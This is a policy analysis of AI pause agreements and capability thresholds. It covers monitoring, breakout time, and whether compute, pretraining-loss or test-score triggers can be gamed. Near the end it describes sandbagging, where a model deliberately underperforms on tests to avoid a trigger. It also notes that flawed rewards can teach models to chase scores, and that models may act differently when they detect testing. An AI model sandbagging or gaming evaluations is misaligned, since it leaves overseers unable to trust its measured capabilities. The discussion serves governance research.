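The amount of monitoring needed also rises during the pause. In Gan's model the countries keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. They don't use the new chips for capability research while they comply, but a country that decides to cheat can. If B starts a secret advance in the second year, it can make the same amount of progress in less time than if it had started on the first day.

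| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, and from month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, both countries would rather race than bear the burden of enough monitoring to prevent cheating. A's lead in capability looked safe when it agreed to the 36-month pause, and it is still as large, but the agreement stops being worth keeping just over halfway through.

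Inspectors who take ten months to uncover a secret advance would be fast enough to deter it at the start of this pause but too slow a year later. If A also needs two months to restart its research after a finding, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. Without that delay, cooperation would still end at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of six. By the same logic, limits on new chips would make cooperation last longer.

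Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible through month 31.8, when the pause is so close to its planned end that B could not catch up before A restarted. If the countries spent their whole gain on monitoring at this lower cost, the chance that an early secret advance succeeded would fall to about 26 percent. At double the original cost, no agreement is possible even on the first day.

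The parties can also make the pause itself more valuable. Gan considers a rule that B must match A's safety research while both comply. In the underlying simulation, this rule lowers the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoff table raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends the agreement to month 25.5. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the parties still benefit if this raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

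These dates assume that B depends heavily on ideas that spread from A. A rival that relied on its own research and had as much compute as A would catch up in 4.4 months from the same six-month lag, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A and this rival could never reach an agreement at Gan's original cost, but they could at half that cost.

If the two sides are level, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats. The window for cooperation then depends on how large a lead must be before the other side can no longer respond. If that lead is twelve months, cooperation is possible until month 12.4, but if it is six months, cooperation is never possible. The leading American companies are closer to this case than to that of A and B, but their own government could inspect them more easily than it could inspect a foreign rival, and could punish a breach without restarting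 the race.

### What the dates depend on

Gan says there is no evidence for the values placed on survival and control. Small changes to them can move the last workable date by months. If A would win 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of 50 percent, B gains less from cooperating, and the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to month 2.9. The direction of each effect is a more useful result because it does not depend on having the right date.

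The threat to restart must also be believable. After discovering a secret advance, A can restart, which is worth 1.0 to A, or keep waiting, which is worth 0.6. A prefers to restart in this example only because the race is not too dangerous. In the simulation behind the model, an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that level of risk, A would rather let B win than race, and because B knows this, no amount of monitoring deters B. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. The governments most worried about AI may therefore find it hardest to threaten a race credibly. Lower danger makes the threat more believable but also reduces the value of the pause. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent, cooperation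 at the original monitoring cost lasts for a few days.

Another doubtful assumption in Gan's model is that A loses its position once B draws level with A's frozen models. In the same simulation, if B cheats from the first day and A waits out the full 36 months, B overtakes those models. But A restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. B's secret progress therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because B could use it against A before A caught up.

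Gan also assumes that every finding is true and that both countries can see it. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that real findings would be less clear, since the same benchmarks supported anything from a 10 percent speed-up to almost a tripling. Inspectors during a pause would have an easier task, because they would only need to know whether capability research was happening, not how fast. They would still have to tell it apart from permitted safety research and work for customers, and would sometimes get it wrong.

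Mistakes would be serious because the response to a finding is to restart the race. With one false alarm every ten years on average, a 36-month pause would have a 26 percent chance of collapsing even though both sides had complied. A could guard against this by investigating each finding before it responded. However, the investigation would use up part of the response window, which has little time to spare according to Gan's figures.

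## Why stop just below the line, and is that a failure?

Inspectors may eventually catch a developer that crosses a line in secret, but a developer that stops just short of the line has kept its promise, so they have nothing to report. Whether this threshold avoidance matters depends on what the developer gave up by stopping there and how quickly it could go further.

### Why a sudden cost leaves a gap above the line

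Suppose that crossing a capability line costs a developer $2 billion, because it must pause for a few months while its rivals keep working. Each point of capability beyond the line is worth $100 million to it. If it goes 5 points past the line, it gains $500 million but loses $2 billion, so it would have done better to stop below the line. At 20 points it breaks even, and at 35 it is $1.5 billion ahead. Crossing is profitable only if the developer goes more than 20 points past the line, so developers either stay under it or go well past it.

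Economists call a jump in cost at a threshold a notch. It leaves an empty range just above the line, and the width of that range in points is the cost of crossing divided by the value of a point. If a point is worth $100 million, a cost of $4 billion would empty 40 points. Obligations that grow gradually with capability would shrink the range.

A notch can also lead a developer to take larger steps. Suppose a company is 2 points below the line and has an upgrade worth 10 points. Releasing it would take the company only 8 points past the line, at a net loss of $1.2 billion. The company might hold the upgrade back until it has enough improvements to gain 40 points at once. Safety researchers would then never see the models in between, which would have given them some warning of what the stronger one could do.

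Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish strict limits, which forbid anything above them, from regulated limits, above which a developer needs a licence or monitoring. A strict limit on compute can stop a training run at the line. A strict limit on capability is harder to apply, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and a single run can take a model well past the line.

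This reasoning holds only if the developer that crosses the line is the only one that has to pause. If all developers must pause when any of them crosses, one that stays below the line may still have to pause because a rival crossed it. Suppose A has 99 points, B has 95, and both must pause for 24 months as soon as either reaches 100. If A waits, B gets there in half a month at its usual 10 points a month, and A spends the pause one point behind. If A crosses first, it spends the pause about 4 points ahead. If each point is worth $10 million a month, waiting costs A $1.2 billion. A joint pause therefore encourages developers to race to the line. If the pause is so costly that even the leader would rather avoid it, all the developers might stay just below the line, but only while each trusts the others to do the same.

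### What French employers do at 49 workers

The best-known measurements of a gap like this come from studies of French labour law. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report its labour contracts to the government every month, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of these duties from tax records for all French firms between 1995 and 2007. Their main results concern manufacturing firms in 2000.

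Normally the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. In France, unusually many firms report between 46 and 49 employees, the number drops sharply at 50, and there are unusually few firms until about 59. After that the smooth decline resumes, but at a lower level than you would expect from the number of smaller firms. The excess just below 50 and the shortage just above it suggest that some firms avoid crossing the line. The lower level among larger firms suggests that firms above the line also stay smaller than they otherwise would.

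From this pattern, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties add 2.3 percent to the cost of labour. For a firm with exactly 50 employees, the total added cost was only about a fifth of one worker's average wage, so even a small jump in cost can leave a visible gap. Firms just below the line were also more likely to stay the same size. About 12 percent of those with 49 employees still had 49 a year later, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

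There is also some evidence that firms leap past the line. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that firms just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate, and that they increased their patenting less than other firms when demand in their export markets grew. But the rule that took effect at 50 employees discouraged only small improvements. Firms that did innovate tended to "swing for the fence", seeking an advance large enough to take them well past the line.

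However, many of the firms that reported 49 employees probably had more. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculates each firm's size from social security records, which list every employee and are much harder to manipulate. The peak at 49 disappears in the recalculated sizes. Near the line, the share of firms that reported fewer workers than the records showed rose from about 50 to 70 percent. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out two. The pattern was still visible in firms more than 20 employees over the line.

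Firms avoided works councils by underreporting their size. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when reported size reached 50, but did not jump when actual size reached 50. Askenazy and colleagues explain that unions and workers could usually see only the reported figure, inspectors rarely checked it, and misreporting carried practically no penalty. They also found that firms reporting 49 employees grew as fast as firms reporting slightly more.

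Garicano and colleagues had considered cheating and thought it unlikely to explain much. They pointed to changes that firms had no reason to fake, such as employees working about 3.6 percent more hours a year just below the line. So some of the avoidance may be real. But the peak at 49 employees seems to be mostly concealment. This also weakens the evidence on innovation, because Aghion and colleagues used the same tax records to identify firms just below the line.

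AI developers would often report their own training compute or test results, much as French employers report their own headcount. If many developers reported figures just under a limit, the first thing to check would be whether the figures were true.

### Do AI developers plan around the legal lines?

Two existing laws set thresholds that AI developers could try to stay under. Neither requires a pause, but both impose duties only on companies that cross the threshold.

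The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to restrict access to models and to fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. At Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, 3 percent of a year's turnover would be about $1 billion. But a company that crosses the threshold and follows the rules pays only for compliance.

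California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, fine-tuning counts toward the threshold, and most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

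Several writers have predicted that developers will stay just under these lines. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports this worry about both the compute and revenue thresholds. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by the AI developer Cohere, warned that compute thresholds could give companies a reason to game them. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who expects companies to optimise models to fall below the EU line "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

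There is very little evidence that any developer has stopped just below either line. No published study seems to have measured whether models cluster there, and the available counts show developers exceeding the lines. Pistillo and Villalobos put about 20 models above the EU line at the end of 2024, and a later count by Epoch AI found 33. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Brookings wrote that no model had reached California's line, but the Carnegie Endowment agrees with Epoch AI that a few had.

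These counts can't rule out avoidance by smaller developers. Clustering just below 10^25 FLOP could easily go unnoticed, because many companies don't disclose their training compute and Epoch AI often has to estimate it from hardware, model size or benchmark scores. The difference between 49 and 50 employees is about 2 percent, and nobody can estimate undisclosed training compute that precisely. Garicano and colleagues show that large enough errors in their headcounts would have made the bulge below 50 almost impossible to see.

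The largest developers also have little reason to hold back now. They want models far beyond both lines, and Brookings notes that much of SB 53 writes into law what the major companies already say they do. The burden of crossing is therefore small compared with the value of a better model. A pause would be a far greater burden, so their willingness to cross today's lines is weak evidence of how they would behave near a line that stopped their work.

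Companies can also try to move a line instead of staying under it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes pressure both to raise and to lower the EU threshold. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, while a lower one would reflect that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown how to train strong models with less compute. American officials apparently did something similar before the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

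### When stopping short means that the rule works

If a line is in the right place, a developer that stops just below it has done what the drafters wanted. After March 1976, a 140-kiloton nuclear test complied with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit, whether or not the country had chosen that yield to stay under it. An AI developer that could build a dangerous model but stops at a safe one has made a real concession, and it would be odd to call that a failure just because the company wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing the line.

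This defence works only if the measured quantity tracks the danger. A developer might keep its training compute below a limit but improve the model in ways the limit doesn't count, such as building on existing models or letting the model use more compute when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and a since-revoked 2023 US executive order attach duties to training but not to inference (running a finished model). Developers who respond to a training limit by moving their effort to inference therefore avoid the obligation without necessarily avoiding the danger. The AI Act lets the Commission partly correct for this by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

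A second problem is that several developers can end up close to danger even if the measure is perfectly accurate. Suppose the line is at 100 points, a model becomes gravely dangerous at 112, and five developers have stopped at 100. If each could gain 10 points a month after restarting, all five are about 36 days from danger. A fixed line also gives slower developers time to reach it, so the number this close is likely to grow. If each of the five had an independent 5 percent chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, there would be about a 23 percent chance that at least one did.

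### Measuring the distance in time

In arms control, those 36 days are called breakout time, the time a party would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one if it stopped complying. It matters because inspectors need time to notice a violation. If monitoring produces one finding every ten months on average while a forbidden project is under way, the chance of at least one finding is 11 percent during a 36-day breakout, 70 percent during a one-year breakout, and 95 percent during a 30-month breakout.

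The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers started from a target of this kind. The negotiators wanted Iran to remain at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials had put the time before the deal at two or three months. To lengthen it to a year, the deal barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 percent, keeping more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and running more than a fixed number of centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching. None of these levels was dangerous in itself, but each affected how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

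The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, so Iran could still say it had not made weapons-grade material. But enrichment gets easier as it proceeds. By the standard formula, a country starting with 3.67 percent uranium has roughly a quarter of the total work left, while one starting at 60 percent has about 1 percent left. In 2023 a senior American defence official estimated that Iran needed about 12 days to produce enough material for a bomb.

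AI development may be similar, for a different reason. Stronger models help researchers build their successors, so progress may speed up as models get closer to being dangerous. Suppose models become dangerous at 100 points, and going from 60 to 80 takes a year but going from 80 to 100 takes only six months. Lowering the limit by a quarter, from 80 to 60, would then triple the warning time from six months to 18.

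A proposal from September 2026 applies the Iranian approach to AI. It would set the limit at a level from which a skilled team with ample resources would need two to three years to build a gravely dangerous AI, meaning one that can improve itself without human help or that enables attacks with biological weapons. The limit would move down if methods improved. For example, if someone leaked a technique that made training much more efficient, developers could get from their strongest permitted models to a dangerous one sooner, so the authority in charge could order them to delete those models. It could also reduce the number of chips each party may hold, so that building a dangerous AI would take longer.

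Under such a limit, threshold avoidance would be much less worrying. Even if every developer stopped exactly at the line, the others would still have years to discover that one of them had resumed advancing. But the line would have to be much lower than the point where danger begins, so everyone would give up useful and fairly harmless capability to gain that warning time.

### Can anyone estimate AI breakout time?

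The main objection is that nobody knows how to calculate breakout time for AI. For Iran, analysts have a formula that gives the time needed to produce a bomb's worth of material, based on how much uranium the country holds, how enriched it is and how many centrifuges are running, although a secret plant would make the result wrong. AI has no such formula. Evaluators also struggle to measure how capable a current model is, and they don't know exactly which level would be dangerous until a model reaches it.

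The speed of progress is uncertain too. Suppose an authority had set a limit 24 months short of danger, assuming progress would continue at its old pace. If progress had sped up as METR found at Anthropic, the true breakout time would be about 22 months at the low end of METR's estimates of the speedup and 8 months at the high end.

The September 2026 proposal tries to allow for such errors. It asks for two to three years because its author wants to be confident of getting at least one, and worries that aiming for one could yield only four months. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it makes the limit very strict. The author thinks AI could improve itself without human help within one to two years at the current pace, which would put today's best models over the proposed line already. The proposal would therefore have companies delete at least some of them.

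Deleting them might not be enough. According to the proposal, open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only six to eight months behind the leading ones. If the leaders are one to two years from danger, a team starting from the best open models would be roughly 18 to 32 months away at the same pace. No agreement can recall models that have already been widely copied, so that is about as much time as limits on models alone could provide. Any further delay would have to come from tight controls on chips.

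A limit that moves down also gives developers new reasons to hide things. A developer that discovers a more efficient training method would do better to keep quiet, because reporting it would lower its own permitted level. Other developers would resent having to delete a valuable model because of somebody else's leak. And a company could hide a copy of a model it was told to delete far more easily than Iran could hide a hall full of centrifuges.

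The United States left the Iran deal for political reasons, not because the breakout target had failed, so the deal's collapse is a weaker objection to such targets than it may seem. It does show that setting a target does not ensure compliance, since the deal kept Iran's breakout time at a year only while Iran had a reason to respect the limits behind that figure.

Drafters who choose a fixed line still face the problem of estimating breakout time, because the line leaves some whether or not they have worked out how much. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four name a strict limit on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If the compute available to developers doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would take about five years to grow from the lowest of these limits to the highest.

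## Would a compute trigger be harder to game than a measure of capability?

A well-chosen threshold is of little use if developers can easily manipulate what it measures. A trigger could measure a training run's compute, the resulting model's pretraining loss, its test scores, or its risk as judged by outside assessors. Compute is the easiest of these to count but the weakest indicator of danger. The parties care most about risk itself, so assessed risk is the closest measure, though it is also the easiest to dispute.

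| Measure | Sprint | Concealment | Threshold avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers that already have the chips can rush large runs before the limit binds | Hard for large runs, easier for small ones | Better methods get a stronger model from the same compute |
| Pretraining loss | Developers can keep racing in later stages of training | Outsiders need access to unreleased models | A developer can worsen the number at almost no cost |
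| Test scores | Developers race to be ahead when somebody reaches the line | Outsiders need the same access, and developers may skip tests | Takes a weaker model or deliberate underperformance |
| Assessed risk | Rushing should raise the estimate, which discourages it | Assessors depend on the developer's evidence | A developer can press for a lower estimate |

### Counting chips and hours

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Inspectors who know how many chips a developer is running can work out roughly how much compute it could have used, without seeing the model. The developer knows how much compute a run will use before starting it, so a limit can stop the run before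 a dangerous model exists. A compute limit also gives the developer no reason to avoid measuring, whereas a limit based on dangerous capabilities gives it a reason not to test for them.

One of the most detailed plans for a compute limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither.

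The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The limit would rule out new training runs as large as those for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

A low limit is harder to police. A thousand H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days while drawing about one megawatt, a tenth of what a site must draw to be reliably spotted in satellite images. The draft therefore also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about five years to reach the limit.

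Drafters would also have to define what counts as an operation. The same chip usually performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so if an agreement ignored precision, the same month's work could have two different totals.

### How fast does a compute limit go out of date?

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues concede that a model trained at their compute limit in the future could be much more capable than one trained at the same limit today.

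If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3) and will reach the 10^24 limit after about 4.2. The table also shows a slower rate, in case limits on research halve the pace, and a faster one, in case the pace doubles.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
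|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Threefold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Ninefold | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Scher and colleagues want to be able to postpone superintelligence for decades, and a fixed compute limit couldn't do that alone at any of these rates. Their draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, although inspectors would find research much harder to observe than chips.

The fastest row is no longer far-fetched. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute was probably not the reason. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, disclosed that most Claude models released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some much less. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist,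 said the same day that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it did nothing to slow its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

If Kaplan is right, a trigger at 10^26 might never go off. There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models under that line on purpose. Since June it has asked for a legal threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. If the compute needed to train a model of a given strength falls threefold per year, models of the same strength would fall below the lower threshold too after about two years.

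Neither disclosure gives a rate. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses that methods new in 2026 get about three times as much from each unit of compute. Nesov is an outsider working from public clues, but his guess is consistent with a threefold fall per year or faster. He also points out that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more, and estimates that a model as good as Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the new methods.

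On that estimate, compute limits still constrain a secret project. With 10,000 H100s, about as many as could go undetected by satellites, it would need nine and a half months to train such a model. A year later, after the compute required had fallen by another factor of three, it would need just over three months.

An agreement could lower the compute limit as methods improve, but someone would have to work out how much they had improved by measuring what models can do. A compute trigger can postpone measuring capability for a few years at most.

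### Compute that a training limit misses

After pretraining, developers improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. This stage used to take little compute. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that it took almost as much as pretraining in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. If so, a limit on pretraining compute alone would miss nearly half the compute used to train such models, so drafters should count every stage.

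Run-time compute, which a model uses while answering, is harder to include in a trigger because a finished model can use any amount of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures when developers expanded both reinforcement learning and run-time compute. The two expansions came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. If Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* is correct, leaving out run-time compute matters less than leaving out reinforcement learning.

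AI Futures Project avoids some of these problems by regulating how developers divide their compute. Its proposal would require them to spend at least 70 percent on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for improving capabilities. In Gan's model, where research speed grows with the square root of research compute, a developer that now spends half its compute on research would slow down by a factor of 3.2. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which reduces the slowdown to a factor of 2.2.

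Because these floors apply at every level of capability, developers have no threshold to stay just below, but they do have a reason to mislabel their work. A company could ask a friendly customer to produce training data with its model and send it back, or describe almost any experiment as safety research. AI Futures Project would have auditors check whether customer use is real. To discourage misuse of the safety share, it would require developers to publish the results and nearly all the code, so a company that used this compute to improve its models would be funding work that its competitors could also use.

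Requiring companies to publish their experiments would make the safety research less realistic, because they would keep their best production code out of it. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a floor of 5 percent and raising it if the arrangement works. Some of the raw data may now be easier to get, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measures the company now reports.

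A fixed percentage also slows development most at lower levels of capability, when extra time is worth least. AI Futures Project would therefore adjust the floors as models improve. That would again require measuring capability, and developers would want to score low to avoid stricter floors.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers base shared limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also includes OpenAI's own figures, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors judge where OpenAI stood.

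A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, so the model does as well as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

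Pachocki argues that loss summarises broad ability in a single number and doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures loss on its own source code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 and an unreleased model from November 0.732.

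The recent pace makes it hard to choose a limit on loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months at the recent pace, and in almost a year and a half at the old one. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so the limit could be in the wrong place even if loss were measured perfectly.

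Companies can't compare their figures directly either. Anthropic's first Claude model, from 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's data, which would put it far ahead of every OpenAI model if the two scales were the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes such differences to the test data, the training methods and how each company splits text into tokens. A third party could fix much of this mismatch by testing everyone's models on one private dataset.

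### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's figures and replied with Anthropic's own. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it.

His clearest evidence is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. The table pairs OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them.

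| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

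Loss and capability diverged in the other direction in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but the capability indices did not speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. Whatever the cause, drafters can't rely on a stable relationship between loss and capability.

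Even as a measure of prediction, loss can favour the less accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that this happens because loss rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent every time, so it gets all ten right, and its loss is 0.51. The other gives the right answer a probability of 95 percent on nine questions and 30 percent on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.17.

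Kaplan also argues that developers could evade a loss limit with almost no sacrifice. They could change how training winds down, add a second training objective or neglect the format of the test data. Each can worsen the measured loss while leaving the final product just as good. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so they would have no reason to object. To lower a broad capability score, however, a company would have to ship a worse product or lie about what the product can do.

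Researchers at the AI Futures Project reached a similar view two days earlier. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it gives probability zero to every Z in the test data and −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective for reasons that might be legitimate. Larsen and colleagues suggest letting auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to see whether this reveals hidden ability.

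Kaplan's remaining objection is that a loss limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and flawed rewards in even one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. He supports this with audit scores for four recent Claude models, where lower means less misaligned behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

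Four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan admits. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour there. Better pretraining also has dangers. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors improve too. The question is still open, though work like Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which introduces a way to measure which training pressures spread misaligned traits, may eventually settle it.

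A loss limit would slightly reduce the incentive to sprint before it takes effect. Everyone could continue with reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover, so the ranking wouldn't freeze and a small lead in pretraining on the binding date would be worth less. But the race would then continue there. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

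### Progress in storage

A loss limit stops developers from using better pretraining methods but not from discovering them. If a limit lasted a year and research continued at the 2026 pace, a developer could cut its loss by 0.156 in the first large run afterwards. At OpenAI's earlier pace of 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken about seven years. A rival outside the agreement could also get the unused methods through theft or a leak.

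This may have happened already without any limit. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, which would explain the sudden drop in its loss. The argument rests on public remarks and guesswork, but this explanation is at least as plausible as a sudden jump in the speed of research.

Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, though they think other ways of slowing AI would be better. They would like it more if it came with limits on research into pretraining methods. A delay has value even if some progress returns quickly afterwards, and governments could lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and the parties to amend the standard. That seems reasonable for a first agreement among companies that want it to work, but it is less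 reassuring for rivals that don't trust each other, because they would have to negotiate again over each amendment.

### Could test scores do better?

Tests measure what a finished model can do, including whatever it gained from reinforcement learning. A single test is a poor basis for a trigger because it is informative only over a narrow range of ability. In a simple version of the statistical model behind a composite index, each test has a difficulty and each AI model has an ability, both on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73 percent, a second to 88 and a third to 95. Above that, even large improvements barely raise the score. A composite index puts many tests on one scale, so harder tests can still measure improvement when models score near the maximum on easier ones.

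A capability trigger requires someone to keep supplying harder tests, because no model will ever trigger a threshold set above what the tests can measure. Anthropic describes one benchmark on which models went from about 20 percent in 2024 to the ceiling fifteen months later, and METR has said that Claude Mythos Preview was near the top of what its existing tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

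Testing only released models would also miss the strongest ones. In November, Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4 on the company's index, and its best internal model scored 186.3. A trigger set at 185 would have gone off only if evaluators had access to the internal model.

AI Futures Project recommends including private tests that developers have never seen. Such tests normally stop companies from training a model on the answers to raise its score. Under a pause trigger, a developer may want a low score instead, and could train its model to fail known questions while keeping the underlying ability. This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and a model might also do it on its own if it worked out what the test was for.

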